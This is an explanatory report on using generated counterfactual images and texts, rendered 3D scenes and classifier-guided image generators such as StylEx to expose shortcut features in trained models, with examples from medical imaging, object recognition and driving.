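# Generated counterfactuals and synthetic stress tests for finding hidden shortcuts in AI models

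## What is a generated counterfactual test?

A generated counterfactual test is a way to find out what a trained AI model relies on when it makes a prediction. The tester takes an input, such as a photograph or a written medical case, uses software to make a copy that differs in one property, and runs the model on both versions. If the model's answer changes when only an irrelevant property was altered, the model probably relies on that property. Researchers have run such tests on image classifiers, models that take in both images and text, and language models.

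Generated counterfactual tests are used to find shortcuts. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not what the task is about, so a model that relies on it fails elsewhere. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) gave the idea its present form in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, where they argued that many failures researchers had studied separately, under names like "dataset bias" and "the Clever Hans effect", were symptoms of one problem. Their examples included a language model that found the right line of argument more often than chance by looking for the word "not", and an Amazon hiring tool that favoured men and could infer an applicant's gender from the name of a women's college.

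### How a good test score hides a shortcut

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) is a clear early example from medicine. It describes a neural network trained on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The network reached an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those two systems. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it; guessing gives 0.5.) On X-rays from a third system, in Indiana, its AUC dropped to 0.815. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays had a pneumonia label, against 1.2% at the NIH, so ranking patients by hospital system alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A separate network identified which of the two systems an X-ray came from with more than 99.9% accuracy, in part from a metal token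 that technicians place on the patient.

The team then resampled the training data. When both hospitals had pneumonia in 5% of cases, the network scored about the same internally (0.739) and externally (0.732). When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the internal score rose to 0.899 and the score in Indiana fell to 0.641, so choosing by internal score would have selected the model that did worse in Indiana. By design, the training sets differed only in how the disease was distributed between the hospitals, which strongly suggests that the network was exploiting differences between the hospitals.

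Suppose one rule uses the feature the task is about and is always right, while another uses only the shortcut. The two rules give different answers only on inputs where the shortcut predicts the wrong label. If such inputs make up a share ε of the test set, the shortcut rule's accuracy is 1 − ε, or 98% when ε is 2%. If ε is zero, the shortcut rule scores perfectly too, and no amount of further data from the same source will distinguish the two.

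As a toy example, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons in images where stars always sat in the top right or bottom left corner and moons in the other two. The network could solve this task using shape, location, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It did very well on new images made the same way, but its accuracy fell to chance when the stars and moons could appear anywhere, because it had learned to use location. Training also does not reliably settle on one rule. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed. The copies scored almost identically on ordinary test data (75.9%, with a spread of about 0.1 points) but differed in how well they withstood stress tests, which are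 sets of inputs containing conditions that are rare or missing in ordinary test data.

The informative inputs are therefore the ones where the cue and its usual label don't occur together, and sometimes real data contain enough of them. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, starts with texts that contain a suspicious cue but whose correct label contradicts it. If the classifier assigns the cue's usual label to these texts more often than to texts without the cue, the method tests the cue further. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) deliberately builds a training set without such inputs. It keeps a photograph of a fireboat only if a detector finds water jets in it, and a photograph of a lifeboat only if the detector finds none. Nothing in the resulting 1,406 images separates "fireboat" from "water jet". The paper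 leaves the 520 validation and test images unfiltered, so they still include fireboats with the jets off.

Such photographs are often unavailable, too few, or different in other ways too. The standard example is the cow on a beach, from *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018). A commercial tagging service recognised cows on a pasture with a confidence of 0.99, but its top five tags for two photographs of cows at the shore did not include "cow". In the paper's main experiment, on wildlife cameras, a classifier's error rose from 19% at camera sites it had seen in training to 41% at new ones. But a new site changes the light and camera position as well as the background, so the comparison cannot show which change caused the extra errors. Isolating the effect of the background requires images of the same animal in which only the background differs.

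### Making the altered copy

In this report, the target model is the trained model under test. An attribute is a nameable property of an input that the test varies, such as background, skin tone or an applicant's religion. A counterfactual is a version of an input in which a chosen attribute differs and everything else should stay the same. The generator is whatever produces the counterfactual.

A model need not use every correlation in its training data, so checking which attributes go along with which predictions can wrongly suggest a shortcut. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, with 90% of the horizontal bars red and 90% of the vertical bars green. When they switched each bar's colour and changed nothing else, the predictions stayed the same, because the network,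 given enough training data, had ignored colour. TCAV, an explanation method that works from correlations, nonetheless gave colour an importance of 1.0.

Recolouring a bar is trivial. For a real photograph or a real document the tester needs one of four kinds of generator.

A rendering engine, the kind of software used in video games, computes a picture from a description of a three-dimensional scene. In *3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021), the user supplies 3D models of objects and a set of environments, then chooses "controls" such as rotation, zoom, background or surface texture. The software renders the combinations and records the target model's output on each. The tester makes a counterfactual by changing one entry in the scene description and rendering again. This method requires a 3D model of the object.

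A GAN, or generative adversarial network, consists of two neural networks that train against each other. The first turns random numbers into images, and the second estimates whether an image is real or generated. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) compares the first to counterfeiters and the second to police. After training, the numbers fed to the first network act as a code for the image, and shifting the code in certain directions changes attributes of the picture. A real photograph has no such code, so the tester has to find one that reproduces it. *GAN Inversion* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) surveys methods for doing this. *In-Domain GAN Inversion for Real Image Editing* (2020) reports that editing works better when the code both reproduces the photograph and lies in the region the GAN uses for its own images.

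A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. It makes a picture by starting from pure noise and removing it in many small steps, usually guided by a text prompt. To edit a real photograph, the tester runs the steps backwards to find the noise that leads to that photograph, then runs them forwards again with one part of the prompt changed. Without further constraints, the model may redraw the whole scene when a single word changes. *LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) limits this by reusing the original picture's attention maps for some of the steps. These maps record how the parts of an image relate to each other and to the words of the prompt. Larger edits, such as a change of weather or background, reuse the maps for fewer steps so that more of the picture can change.

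A language model produces an altered text from the original and an instruction to change one thing. This text is the counterfactual if the target model reads text. For a target model that reads images, the altered text can guide an image generator. In *LANCE*, for example, one model captions a photograph, a language model changes the caption's subject, object, background, adjective or medium, and a diffusion model redraws the photograph to match. Prabhu and colleagues needed only about 600 example edits to train the language model to rewrite captions.

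### Two directions of testing

The comparison can start from either an attribute or the prediction. In the more common design, the tester changes an attribute, such as the hair color of a person in a photograph, and checks whether a smile detector changes its answer. In the other design, an algorithm starts from a face that the detector classes as not smiling and searches for a small, realistic change that makes the detector class it as smiling. Curved lips are an expected change, but if a feature unrelated to smiling changes, the model may have learned a shortcut, as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) explains. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) tests such search methods on data with known shortcuts, including face photographs in which a mark like a copyright tag in the bottom right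 corner is correlated with smiling.

Setting the attribute gives a number that is easy to interpret, but only for attributes that a person or program thought to vary. Pushing the prediction doesn't require choosing attributes in advance. However, a classifier will often change its answer after a pixel change too small for people to see, and we learn nothing from such a change about concepts such as hair or smiles. The search therefore has to stay among realistic images, and ideally it changes one concept at a time so that a person can tell what changed. Even then, the result is only a hypothesis. To learn how much the tag in the corner matters in general, someone still has to add it to many photographs, remove it from others, and count how often the prediction changes.

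### Measuring the effect

Let f(x) be the probability that the target model gives to the label of interest, xᵢ an original input and xᵢ′ its edited copy. Over N pairs,

average effect = (1/N) × Σᵢ [ f(xᵢ′) − f(xᵢ) ].

Goyal and colleagues call this the causal concept effect. Statisticians call it the average treatment effect, a term familiar from drug trials. The flip rate is instead the share of pairs on which the target model's decision differs between the two versions.

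The two measures can differ widely. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a fall in probability from 0.95 to 0.85, which lowers the average effect but doesn't flip the decision. An edit that raises the probability for half of the inputs and lowers it equally for the other half has an average effect of zero, but it may still flip many decisions. *CEBaB* (2022), a benchmark for language classifiers, defines an effect for a single text, an average effect, and an absolute version that ignores the sign.

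Neither measure is very informative on its own, because a target model may react to any disturbance. The test therefore includes a control edit, a change that should not affect the model's output. For images, this is usually a plain reconstruction, in which the generator encodes the photograph and redraws it without altering anything. For text, it is usually a paraphrase.

Suppose a tester has 200 photographs of cows on grass, all of which the target model labels "cow". A diffusion model moves each cow to a beach, and the target model now gets 58 of them wrong, a flip rate of 29%. On plain reconstructions of the same photographs, it gets 14 wrong, or 7%. The difference of 44 photographs, or 22 percentage points, is the part that redrawing does not explain. If the mean probability of "cow" is 0.93 on the originals, 0.90 on the reconstructions and 0.66 on the beach images, the beach edit has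 an average effect of −0.27, of which −0.03 comes from the redrawing.

Because both edits start from the same photographs, the tester can also compare the results for each photograph. Suppose 12 of the 14 cows lost in reconstruction are also lost on the beach. Then 46 photographs flip only on the beach and 2 only in reconstruction, and the usual formula for paired proportions gives a difference of 22 percentage points, give or take 6, which is too large for chance. This does not quite prove that the model was relying on grass, because the edit also added sand and sea, and the sea may have led the model to choose another label. Moving the cows to a car park or another meadow would help to separate these explanations. The other meadow would also be a fairer control than reconstruction, because it changes the picture about as much as the beach does, while reconstruction changes it much less.

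Controls have supported the finding in one real test and weakened it in another. Prabhu and colleagues found that a standard classifier scored 79.86% on their original photographs, the same on the reconstructions, and 74.01% on the edited versions, so reconstruction alone did not explain the drop. Yang and colleagues found that switching the patient's gender in medical exam questions flipped 14.9% of a language model's answers, but paraphrasing the questions flipped 14.1%, so most of the flips could have come from the change in wording.

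### What makes a test valid

A flipped prediction is evidence of a shortcut only if the edit made the intended change, changed nothing else relevant, and left the tester knowing the correct answer for the edited input.

For images, Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models*, turned part of this into three measures based on the axioms that counterfactuals obey in Judea Pearl's theory of causation. "Effectiveness" requires that the edit make the intended change, so if it sets the background to "beach", a background detector should then report a beach. The detector is usually another trained classifier, and they warn that it may use shortcuts of its own. "Composition" requires that the image stay the same when an edit sets an attribute to the value it already has. They suggest repeating this empty edit several times, which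 makes the generator's typical corruptions easier to see. "Reversibility" requires that an edit followed by its opposite restore the original image, at least where only one counterfactual is possible. *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction* (2025) uses the same three measures for diffusion models.

A good composition score is necessary but far from proof that nothing else changed. A generator can reproduce a photograph perfectly when asked to change nothing, yet alter the lighting every time it changes the background. In *LANCE*, an edit that turned a woman into a lifeguard also changed the person's apparent gender. Text has a similar problem, because changing a fact in a sentence requires changing its words.

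Whether an edit changes the correct answer depends on the task. Moving a cow to a beach doesn't change the animal's correct label. But when Prabhu and colleagues edited a photograph labelled "space bar", replacing the typewriter with a stapler also removed the space bar, so a model that then gave a different answer made no mistake. Such cases were rare. In a sample of 50 edited images, 15 human raters judged the original label still plausible 95% of the time. Medical cases are harder to judge because a patient's sex is irrelevant to some diagnoses and important for others. A flip rate measures how sensitive a model is to an edit, but not whether that sensitivity is appropriate. A tester who changes the sex in a case history and gets a different diagnosis needs a doctor's view of that case before calling the result a shortcut.

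## What can rendered scenes control that photographs cannot?

The hardest condition for a valid test to meet with an edited photograph is that nothing else relevant changes. Rendering nearly guarantees this because each property of the scene has its own numbers. An object is a mesh, a surface built from many small triangles, with an image of its texture wrapped around it. Six numbers set its pose, three for position and three for rotation. Other numbers set the camera, the lights and the background. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), a test suite for robot-control models, stores the colour of the light as three values for red, green and blue, so "1 0 0" makes everything reddish. It also controls the shadows with a true-or-false switch and can move the camera back to between 1.01 and 2.00 times its original distance.

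Engines can also replay events. A real drive happens only once, so nobody can find out what would have happened if the car had braked a second later. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) uses the driving simulator CARLA to rerun the same traffic scene with only the car's action or one event changed.

Changing a single number in a rendered scene can still change much of the image. For example, moving the camera back leaves fewer pixels from which to recognise the object, so a model can fail at long distance without relying on a shortcut.

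### Too many combinations to try them all

Bordes, Shekhar and colleagues (2023), in *PUG*, built their test scenes in Unreal Engine, which is best known from video games. One of their image sets contains every combination of 70 animals, 64 backgrounds, 3 sizes, 4 textures and 4 camera orientations:

70 × 64 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 215,040 images.

At about a second per image, 64 graphics processors rendered the set in roughly an hour. A second set tests classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. It has 724 objects, 64 backgrounds, 7 sizes, 9 textures, 18 camera orientations, 18 object orientations and 7 light levels. The full grid would be

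724 × 64 × 7 × 9 × 18 × 18 × 7 ≈ 6.6 billion images,

which would keep the same 64 processors busy for more than three years. The team varied one factor at a time instead, and needed only 88,328 images, or 122 per object.

But such a set misses failures that occur only when two factors combine. Leclerc and colleagues found that their classifier was usually right about an orange at double zoom, but not when the orange was also in front of one particular sunny mountain landscape. Random sampling can catch such combinations. *MAPS* (Galella, Wehrheim and colleagues, 2026) varies nine factors at once and renders 5,000 scenes per object. A grid with only three values per factor would need 3⁹ = 19,683 scenes. *MAPS* instead uses Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each factor's range into as many slices as there are scenes and uses every slice once. A regression then estimates how much each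 factor contributes to the classifier's errors.

### Familiar objects in unusual poses

A tester who mainly wants to find failures can have an algorithm search for them. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) did this for Inception-v3, an image classifier from Google. They used 3D models of 30 things, mostly vehicles or street objects, chosen for realism from about 100 they had bought. They first checked that the classifier could recognize rendered objects. It scored 83.2% on 36 ordinary views of each object, compared with 77.5% on ImageNet photographs.

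They then put each object in random positions and rotations against a plain background. For the median object, Inception-v3 classified 3.09% of poses correctly. Starting from correctly classified poses, they changed one position or rotation value at a time and recorded the smallest change that caused an error. Typically, 8 degrees of pitch or a sideways shift of two pixels was enough.

The directed search starts with a chosen wrong label and looks for a pose that produces it. The program nudges each pose number up and down, renders both versions, and moves in whichever direction makes the wrong label more probable. A median of 92% of these searches reached the chosen label, compared with 78% for random sampling.

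The 3% figure comes from random draws, which include a distant, upside-down school bus as readily as a nearby upright one, so it isn't a failure rate for any real street. Some poses are hard for people too, and Alcorn and colleagues consider naming an object in any arbitrary pose an ill-posed task. But in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024), four out of five vision networks named all 51 objects correctly when the objects were upright, and people with unlimited viewing time clearly beat the networks on the unusual poses.

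Other models also failed on most of the poses that Inception-v3 had confidently got wrong. AlexNet, an older network, misclassified 99.9% of them, but this is weak evidence that the models share a weakness to particular poses, because AlexNet also misclassified 99.67% of random poses. The results for YOLOv3, an object detector trained on different photographs, are better evidence. It was right on 81% of the poses that Inception-v3 had confidently recognised, but on only 24.5% of those that Inception-v3 had got wrong.

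Retraining AlexNet with unusual poses added to its training data reduced its error on random poses of the training objects to 6.7%, but its error on seven other objects was still 89.2%. The network had apparently learned what the training objects look like from odd angles, but little about odd angles in general.

### Backgrounds, textures and the coffee in the mug

A model may fail on an unusual pose only because its training photographs lacked that pose. To show a shortcut, the tester has to vary something other than the object. Leclerc and colleagues did this in 2021, using 3D models from 16 classes to test a ResNet-18, which is a small ImageNet classifier.

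Researchers rendered a coffee mug in 408 environments. The classifier did best in front of skies, fields and mountains and worst in front of indoor and city scenes, the opposite of what we would expect if it relied on context, since mugs are usually indoors. Clutter seems to explain the results better, because accuracy fell as the number of edges in the background rose. Texture had a much larger effect. When the researchers covered objects such as a teapot and a hammer in the skins of seven animals, the classifier misclassified 90 to 95% of the images it had previously got right, and its new answers usually matched the skin better than the shape.

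The team's best example of a shortcut also involved the mug. Accuracy fell whenever the inside of the mug was visible. The team noticed that mugs in ImageNet photographs usually contain coffee, so they wrote a control that fills the mug with any mixture of water, milk and coffee. The classifier gave the same answer for every liquid at only 20.7% of viewpoints. Coffee made "coffee mug" most likely, water pushed the answer towards "bucket", and milk pushed it towards "cup" or "pill bottle". One author went from the idea to this result in less than a day.

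One weakness of this test is that the classifier recognised the 3D mug in only 13.4% of easy views on a white background, so its predictions were unreliable even when the mug was empty. But unreliability alone wouldn't shift predictions towards the correct label when coffee was added, so the direction of the effect is better evidence than the 20.7% figure.

In 2023, Bordes and colleagues compared many classifiers on photographs and rendered scenes. ResNet-50 scored 81.5% on ImageNet photographs, but 35.7% on renders that varied the object's size, 29.5% on those that varied the background and 13.6% on those that varied the lighting. The rendering itself may cause part of this drop, so the comparisons between models are more useful than the absolute scores. One vision transformer scored 0.7 points higher than another model, Swin, on ImageNet but lower on every rendered factor.

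They also used rendering to remove a shortcut from a test of vision-language models. In ARO, an existing benchmark, a model must choose between captions such as "the horse eating the grass" and "the grass eating the horse". It can do this without using the picture, because only one caption is plausible. In a rendered scene, an elephant can stand on the left as plausibly as on the right. The models scored between 46.7% and 52.0% when they had to identify which side a single animal was on, and guessing would give 50%.

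### Rendered tests in 2025 and 2026

*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) provides the clearest recent evidence of shortcuts, in driving models. It contains 100 pairs of short routes in the CARLA simulator. Both routes in a pair have the same road and traffic, but one contains a single change. Across seven learned driving models, the success rate was on average 22.8% lower on the changed routes than on the unchanged ones. A rule-based driver with full access to the simulator's data still completed 95.3% of the changed routes, so they were drivable.

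Changing the objects in roadworks scenes gave the most striking results. TransFuser++, which combines a camera with laser scanning, scored 33 out of 100 on ordinary construction sites and zero once the main warning sign was removed. PlanT 2.0, which receives the exact position of every object from the simulator, scored 100 on the ordinary sites and zero without the traffic cones, even though the large warning sign remained. PlanT also swerved to avoid roadworks in a neighbouring lane and a mailbox placed on the centre line, where a cone might stand. It had evidently learned to react to cones instead of checking whether its lane was free.

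*Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (Sorokin and Friedl, 2026) renders the inside of a car and asks vision-language models about details such as the driver, the seat belt and the luggage. Its search keeps the scenes with the worst answers, recombines their settings, changes a few and renders again. A scene counts as a failure if any answer is wrong. GPT-5-Chat failed on 71.7% of random scenes and 88.2% of those found by the search; for the lighter of two BMW prototypes, the figures were 30.0% and 61.7%. The higher figures come from scenes selected for difficulty, so they are poor estimates of how often the systems fail in ordinary cars. The search also does not identify why a system fails. GPT-5-Chat's most common error was mistaking a happy driver for a serious one, and finding the cause would take a further test that varies one setting at a time.

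Yee, Wang and colleagues (2026) addressed a different problem in *SynDORBench*: a person can be present in a dark scene but impossible to see. They rendered people at distances of 5.4, 10.8 and 23 metres in four kinds of light. For the night scenes, they used human judgements on 2,000 images to estimate where a viewer could make out the person. Failures depended more on how many pixels the person covered than on model size, and several small open models did better than larger commercial ones. These failures seem to reflect mostly a limited ability to detect small figures rather than a shortcut.

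Camera distance and elevation were also among the three strongest influences in all 20 classifiers that Galella and colleagues tested, while lighting mattered less. In the 2023 scenes from Unreal Engine, lighting produced the lowest scores. The two results needn't conflict, because a factor's apparent importance depends on how far the tester varies it. Any classifier will look sensitive to light if the range extends to near darkness.

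### Do the failures recur outside the renderer?

A model trained on photographs may fail on a render just because it is a render. *VoLo* (2026) reports that standard vision tools often found no mug or plate in images from MuJoCo, a robot simulator with flat shading, but worked on images from an engine that traces the paths of light. *ROBOGATE* (2026) reports that robot-control models failed completely when moved from one simulator to another, even with standard lighting and the object in the centre. Differences in physics as well as appearance may have contributed. If a model already fails on the unaltered scene, varying the lighting can't show how lighting affects it.

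The best way to check a rendered result is to rebuild the scene physically. Leclerc and colleagues matched a real room to a 3D model of it and chose ten renders of each object, five that the classifier got right and five that it got wrong. They used a phone app to help place the real objects to match, then photographed them. The classifier was right or wrong on the photograph, as it had been on the matching render, in 85% of cases. Because half of the renders were chosen as failures, unrelated results would have agreed only 50% of the time. Agreement was weaker for metallic objects such as the hammer and the drill, whose reflections are hard to model.

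Sorokin and Friedl recreated 53 of their scenes in a real car, using a doll for the baby, and found 89% agreement between the rendered and real versions. This is less impressive than it sounds, because they counted single answers and models get many of those right in both versions. If a model were right 90% of the time in each, with unrelated errors, agreement would still be 82%. They also tried to make the renders more photographic with image generators, but the generators moved the driver's arms or shifted the camera, which removed the control that rendering was meant to provide.

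Alcorn and colleagues also worked from photographs to renders, collecting 150 photographs that Inception-v3 had misclassified and posing their 3D objects to match. When the photograph showed an unusual view, the classifier failed on 98.3% of the matching renders, though it failed on nearly all unusual poses anyway. When the photograph looked ordinary, the classifier got about 45% of the matching renders right, so some failures on real photographs did not recur in the renders.

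*Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta, 2026) found the same asymmetry in an experiment that added patches of noise to a small rover's camera images, first in simulation and then on the real machine. Of the tests that failed in simulation, 95% also failed in reality, but the simulation predicted only 67% of the real failures. The patches altered the image rather than the scene, so these figures may not carry over to changes in pose or background. Still, a failure in a good simulator seems to be decent evidence of a real problem, while a pass is much weaker evidence of safety.

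Rendered tests are also limited by the supply of 3D models. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) noted that a very large database of high-quality models did not exist. Coverage has since grown from 151 ImageNet classes in the 2023 Unreal Engine set to 560 in the 2,618-mesh collection by Galella and colleagues. That collection covers at least 80% of the classes for musical instruments, furniture and vehicles, but only about 13% of mammal classes and 5 of the 118 dog breeds. A tester who suspects that a classifier identifies huskies by the snow around them will probably have to edit real photographs instead.

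## How do the style controls of an image generator expose what a classifier uses?

People design rendering engines with a separate number for each property of a scene, but some image generators develop similar controls without being designed to. StyleGAN2, a GAN that makes photographic images, turns random numbers into a code of 512 numbers, which each layer of the network then converts into "style" numbers. Each style number sets the strength of one channel, a grid of values that the layer computes while making the picture. *StyleSpace Analysis* (Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman, 2020) calls the full set of style numbers StyleSpace. A generator of faces at 1,024 × 1,024 pixels has 9,088 style numbers, 3,040 of which affect only colour.

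Wu and colleagues generated 1,000 faces to find out what the other 6,048 numbers do, and computed which pixels would change if each number changed slightly. They compared these pixels with a map of the hair, mouth, clothes and other regions, and found 1,871 numbers that consistently affected a single region. For example, separate numbers control whether the ear is visible, what shape it is and whether it has an earring. StyleSpace scored 0.75 and the 512-number code scored 0.54 on a scale where 1 means every number controls at most one attribute.

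The team looked for 26 attributes and found that 16, including grey hair, had at least one number that changed them cleanly. The other ten, such as looking young or chubby, had no such number and typically changed along with other attributes. Entanglement is this tendency of a generator to change several attributes when only one was meant to change.

If one style number changes only the earring, a tester can increase it and watch the target model's output. To do this with a real photograph, the tester must first find the style numbers that reproduce it. Wu and colleagues got the closest copies by searching StyleSpace directly, but those copies looked the least natural after editing. A generator trained only to make realistic pictures may also have no control for the detail that the target model relies on.

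### Training the generator around the classifier

*Explaining in Style* (Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2021) addressed both problems with StylEx, which trains a new StyleGAN2 for each target model while keeping the target model fixed. An encoder network turns each training photograph x into a code. StylEx attaches the target model's output C(x) to this code and computes the style numbers from the result. The generator then uses those numbers to draw a copy, x′. Because the style numbers depend partly on C(x), some of them tend to control features that affect the target model's output.

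The encoder and generator learn together by minimising a sum of four penalties:

loss = L_adv + L_reg + L_rec + L_cls.

The first, L_adv, is the usual GAN penalty for unrealistic pictures. L_reg is a standard part of StyleGAN2's training that keeps the generator well behaved. L_rec penalises differences between the photograph and its copy, both in the pixels and in the code that the encoder assigns to each. L_cls is the new part. It compares the target model's output on the copy with its output on the original, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

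L_cls = Σₖ Cₖ(x′) × ln[ Cₖ(x′) / Cₖ(x) ],

where k runs over the possible labels. Suppose the target model gives a photographed leaf a 0.9 probability of being sick. If it gives the copy 0.9 as well, the penalty is zero. At 0.5 the penalty is 0.51, and at 0.1 it is 1.76. A copy that leaves out a few small brown spots may look almost perfect in terms of pixels, but it incurs a large penalty if the spots were the reason for the verdict.

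### One round of AttFind

After training, a procedure called AttFind searches for the style numbers that most affect the target model's output. Suppose the target model separates cats from dogs. AttFind takes a set of images classed as "cat", raises and lowers each style number on each image, and records the change in the "dog" score (a logit, the raw value that the model later converts into a probability). Here are made-up results for four cats and three style numbers. Changing either of the first two in the opposite direction lowers the "dog" score.

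| Edit | Cat 1 | Cat 2 | Cat 3 | Cat 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number 1 up (larger pupils) | +2.0 | +1.8 | +0.2 | +0.4 | +1.1 |
| Number 2 down (drooping ears) | +0.3 | +0.1 | +1.9 | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Number 3 up | +2.4 | +1.6 | +1.2 | +1.2 | +1.6 |
| Number 3 down | +0.8 | +0.6 | +1.0 | +0.8 | +0.8 |

Number 3 has the largest mean, but AttFind discards it because both directions raise the "dog" score. Increasing and decreasing a real attribute should push the prediction in opposite directions. If both raise the score, the edit may just be damaging the picture. AttFind therefore picks number 1. With a threshold of 1.5, larger pupils are enough to explain cats 1 and 2, so AttFind removes them. In the second round, drooping ears have a mean of +1.2 over the two remaining cats, so AttFind picks number 2 and removes cat 3. It repeats this until no images are left or it has found as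 many attributes as the tester asked for.

Removing the explained images keeps the list varied; otherwise, the top ten attributes might all be slight variations on pupil size. The procedure doesn't name the attributes, so a person has to look at the edited pictures and recognise that the pupils or ears have changed.

### How many decisions can ten attributes flip?

*Explaining in Style* tests StylEx on 1,000 images for each of six classifiers, changing up to ten attributes per image and counting how many decisions flip. It compares StylEx with two simpler versions. The first takes an ordinary StyleGAN2 and picks the style numbers whose average values differ most between the two classes, as Wu and colleagues had done to find controls for known labels. The second runs AttFind on an ordinary StyleGAN2.

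| Classifier | Class differences, ordinary generator | AttFind, ordinary generator | AttFind, generator trained with the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased and healthy retinas | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Wild cat species | 11.8% | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Sick and healthy leaves | 14.6% | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Cats and dogs | 1.0% | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Faces, by apparent age | 16.9% | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Faces, by apparent gender | 14.3% | 82.7% | 83.2% |

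For faces, nearly all the improvement comes from AttFind. An ordinary face generator already has the right controls, and the hard part is choosing the ones the classifier responds to, which often aren't the ones that merely vary between the classes. For leaves and retinas, the generator itself has to change.

The retina classifier detects diabetic macular oedema, a swelling whose signs are small and confined to a few spots. A retina without these signs still looks realistic, so a generator trained only for realism is penalised little for leaving them out. The ordinary generator left them out, and all its retinas came out as healthy. None of its controls could add or remove the disease, so no combination of ten controls could change the classifier's decision. L_cls prevents this by penalising the generator whenever the classifier labels its copy of a diseased retina as healthy.

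The 100% figure calls for some caution because the generator learned from the classifier's output and could in principle have learned to draw marks that sway the classifier but mean nothing to a doctor. The top attributes did, however, match known signs of the disease. A short list of attributes can also leave out most of what a classifier uses. With cats and dogs, the ten strongest attributes flipped only a quarter of the decisions, and it took 40 to flip 94% because the two animals differ in so many ways.

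An attribute is also of little use if people can't tell what it is. In a user study, participants watched animations of an attribute changing, then picked which of two other animations showed the same attribute. They were right 92 to 98% of the time, compared with 65 to 91% for attributes chosen by class differences. The study covered faces, leaves, and cats and dogs, but not the retinas. Other participants described each change in a few words, and all of them used the word "glasses" for the attribute that most affected the age classifier. Relying on glasses looks like a shortcut, since older people are more likely to wear them but wearing them doesn't make a person older.

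### Eyeliner and collarbones

The largest application of StylEx is a medical study, *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues, 2023), which appeared in a journal in 2024. It applied StylEx to three kinds of image and eight predictions, including HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar. Doctors cannot make several of these predictions from such images.

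| Image | Prediction | AUC | A change that made the prediction more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front of the eye | Cataract | 0.873 | Spokes in the lens |
| Front of the eye | Low haemoglobin | 0.791 | Thicker eyeliner |
| Front of the eye | High HbA1c | 0.702 | Paler eyelid margin |
| Retina | Smoker | 0.708 | Wider veins |
| Retina | High blood pressure | 0.778 | Narrower arteries |
| Retina | Male | 0.939 | More visible vessels behind the retina |
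| Chest X-ray | Abnormal | 0.969 | Larger left ventricle |
| Chest X-ray | Black | 0.961 | Lower collarbones |

The team shifted each style number by four standard deviations in both directions on 1,000 images and counted how often the predicted probability moved by more than 0.15. After filtering, 42 attributes remained across the eight tasks. A panel of doctors, engineers and social scientists discussed 15 of them.

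Some of the results served as positive controls, cases where the right answer was already known. Doctors recognise one type of cataract by its spokes, an enlarged heart is a standard abnormality on an X-ray, and earlier research had linked smoking to wider retinal veins. StylEx found all three, which is good evidence that it can recover what a classifier uses, but weaker evidence that the other features it found are equally sound.

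Eyeliner is the clearest shortcut. Thicker, denser eyeliner made the classifier more likely to predict low haemoglobin. The team had also trained the classifier to predict sex, and eyeliner pushed that prediction towards female. Low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, and women wear more eyeliner than men, so the classifier had probably learned to use make-up as a sign of sex. The classifier also responded to paler blood vessels on the white of the eye, which are a real sign of anaemia.

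A thicker pale ring around the cornea made the blood sugar classifier less likely to predict high HbA1c, even though the ring and high HbA1c both become more common with age. The photographs came from an eye-screening programme in Los Angeles that referred its sickest patients elsewhere, so the older patients who remained were unusually healthy. The classifier seems to have learned this side effect of the referral system.

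The collarbone result is harder to interpret. Collarbones that sat higher relative to the top of the lungs made the race classifier less likely to predict that a patient was Black. Collarbones usually appear higher on X-rays taken from the front at a hospital bedside than on those taken from behind with the patient standing. The panel expected Black patients to have a larger share of bedside X-rays because they are hospitalised more often, which would have produced the opposite effect. In this dataset, however, bedside images made up 68.9% of X-rays of Black patients and 75.9% of those of white patients, which fits the result. Lang and Cole-Lewis (2024) present the X-ray view as the likely link in a blog summary of the same title, but the paper itself recommends further investigation.

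Even if the X-ray view explains the collarbones, it can't explain much of the classifier's ability to predict race. The counts in the paper imply that ranking patients by view alone would give an AUC of about 0.53, barely better than guessing, while the classifier reached 0.961. By contrast, for the pneumonia network in the first section, ranking by hospital alone gave 0.861. The race classifier must get most of its information from something else, and denser-looking bones, another attribute on its list, are only one possible source.

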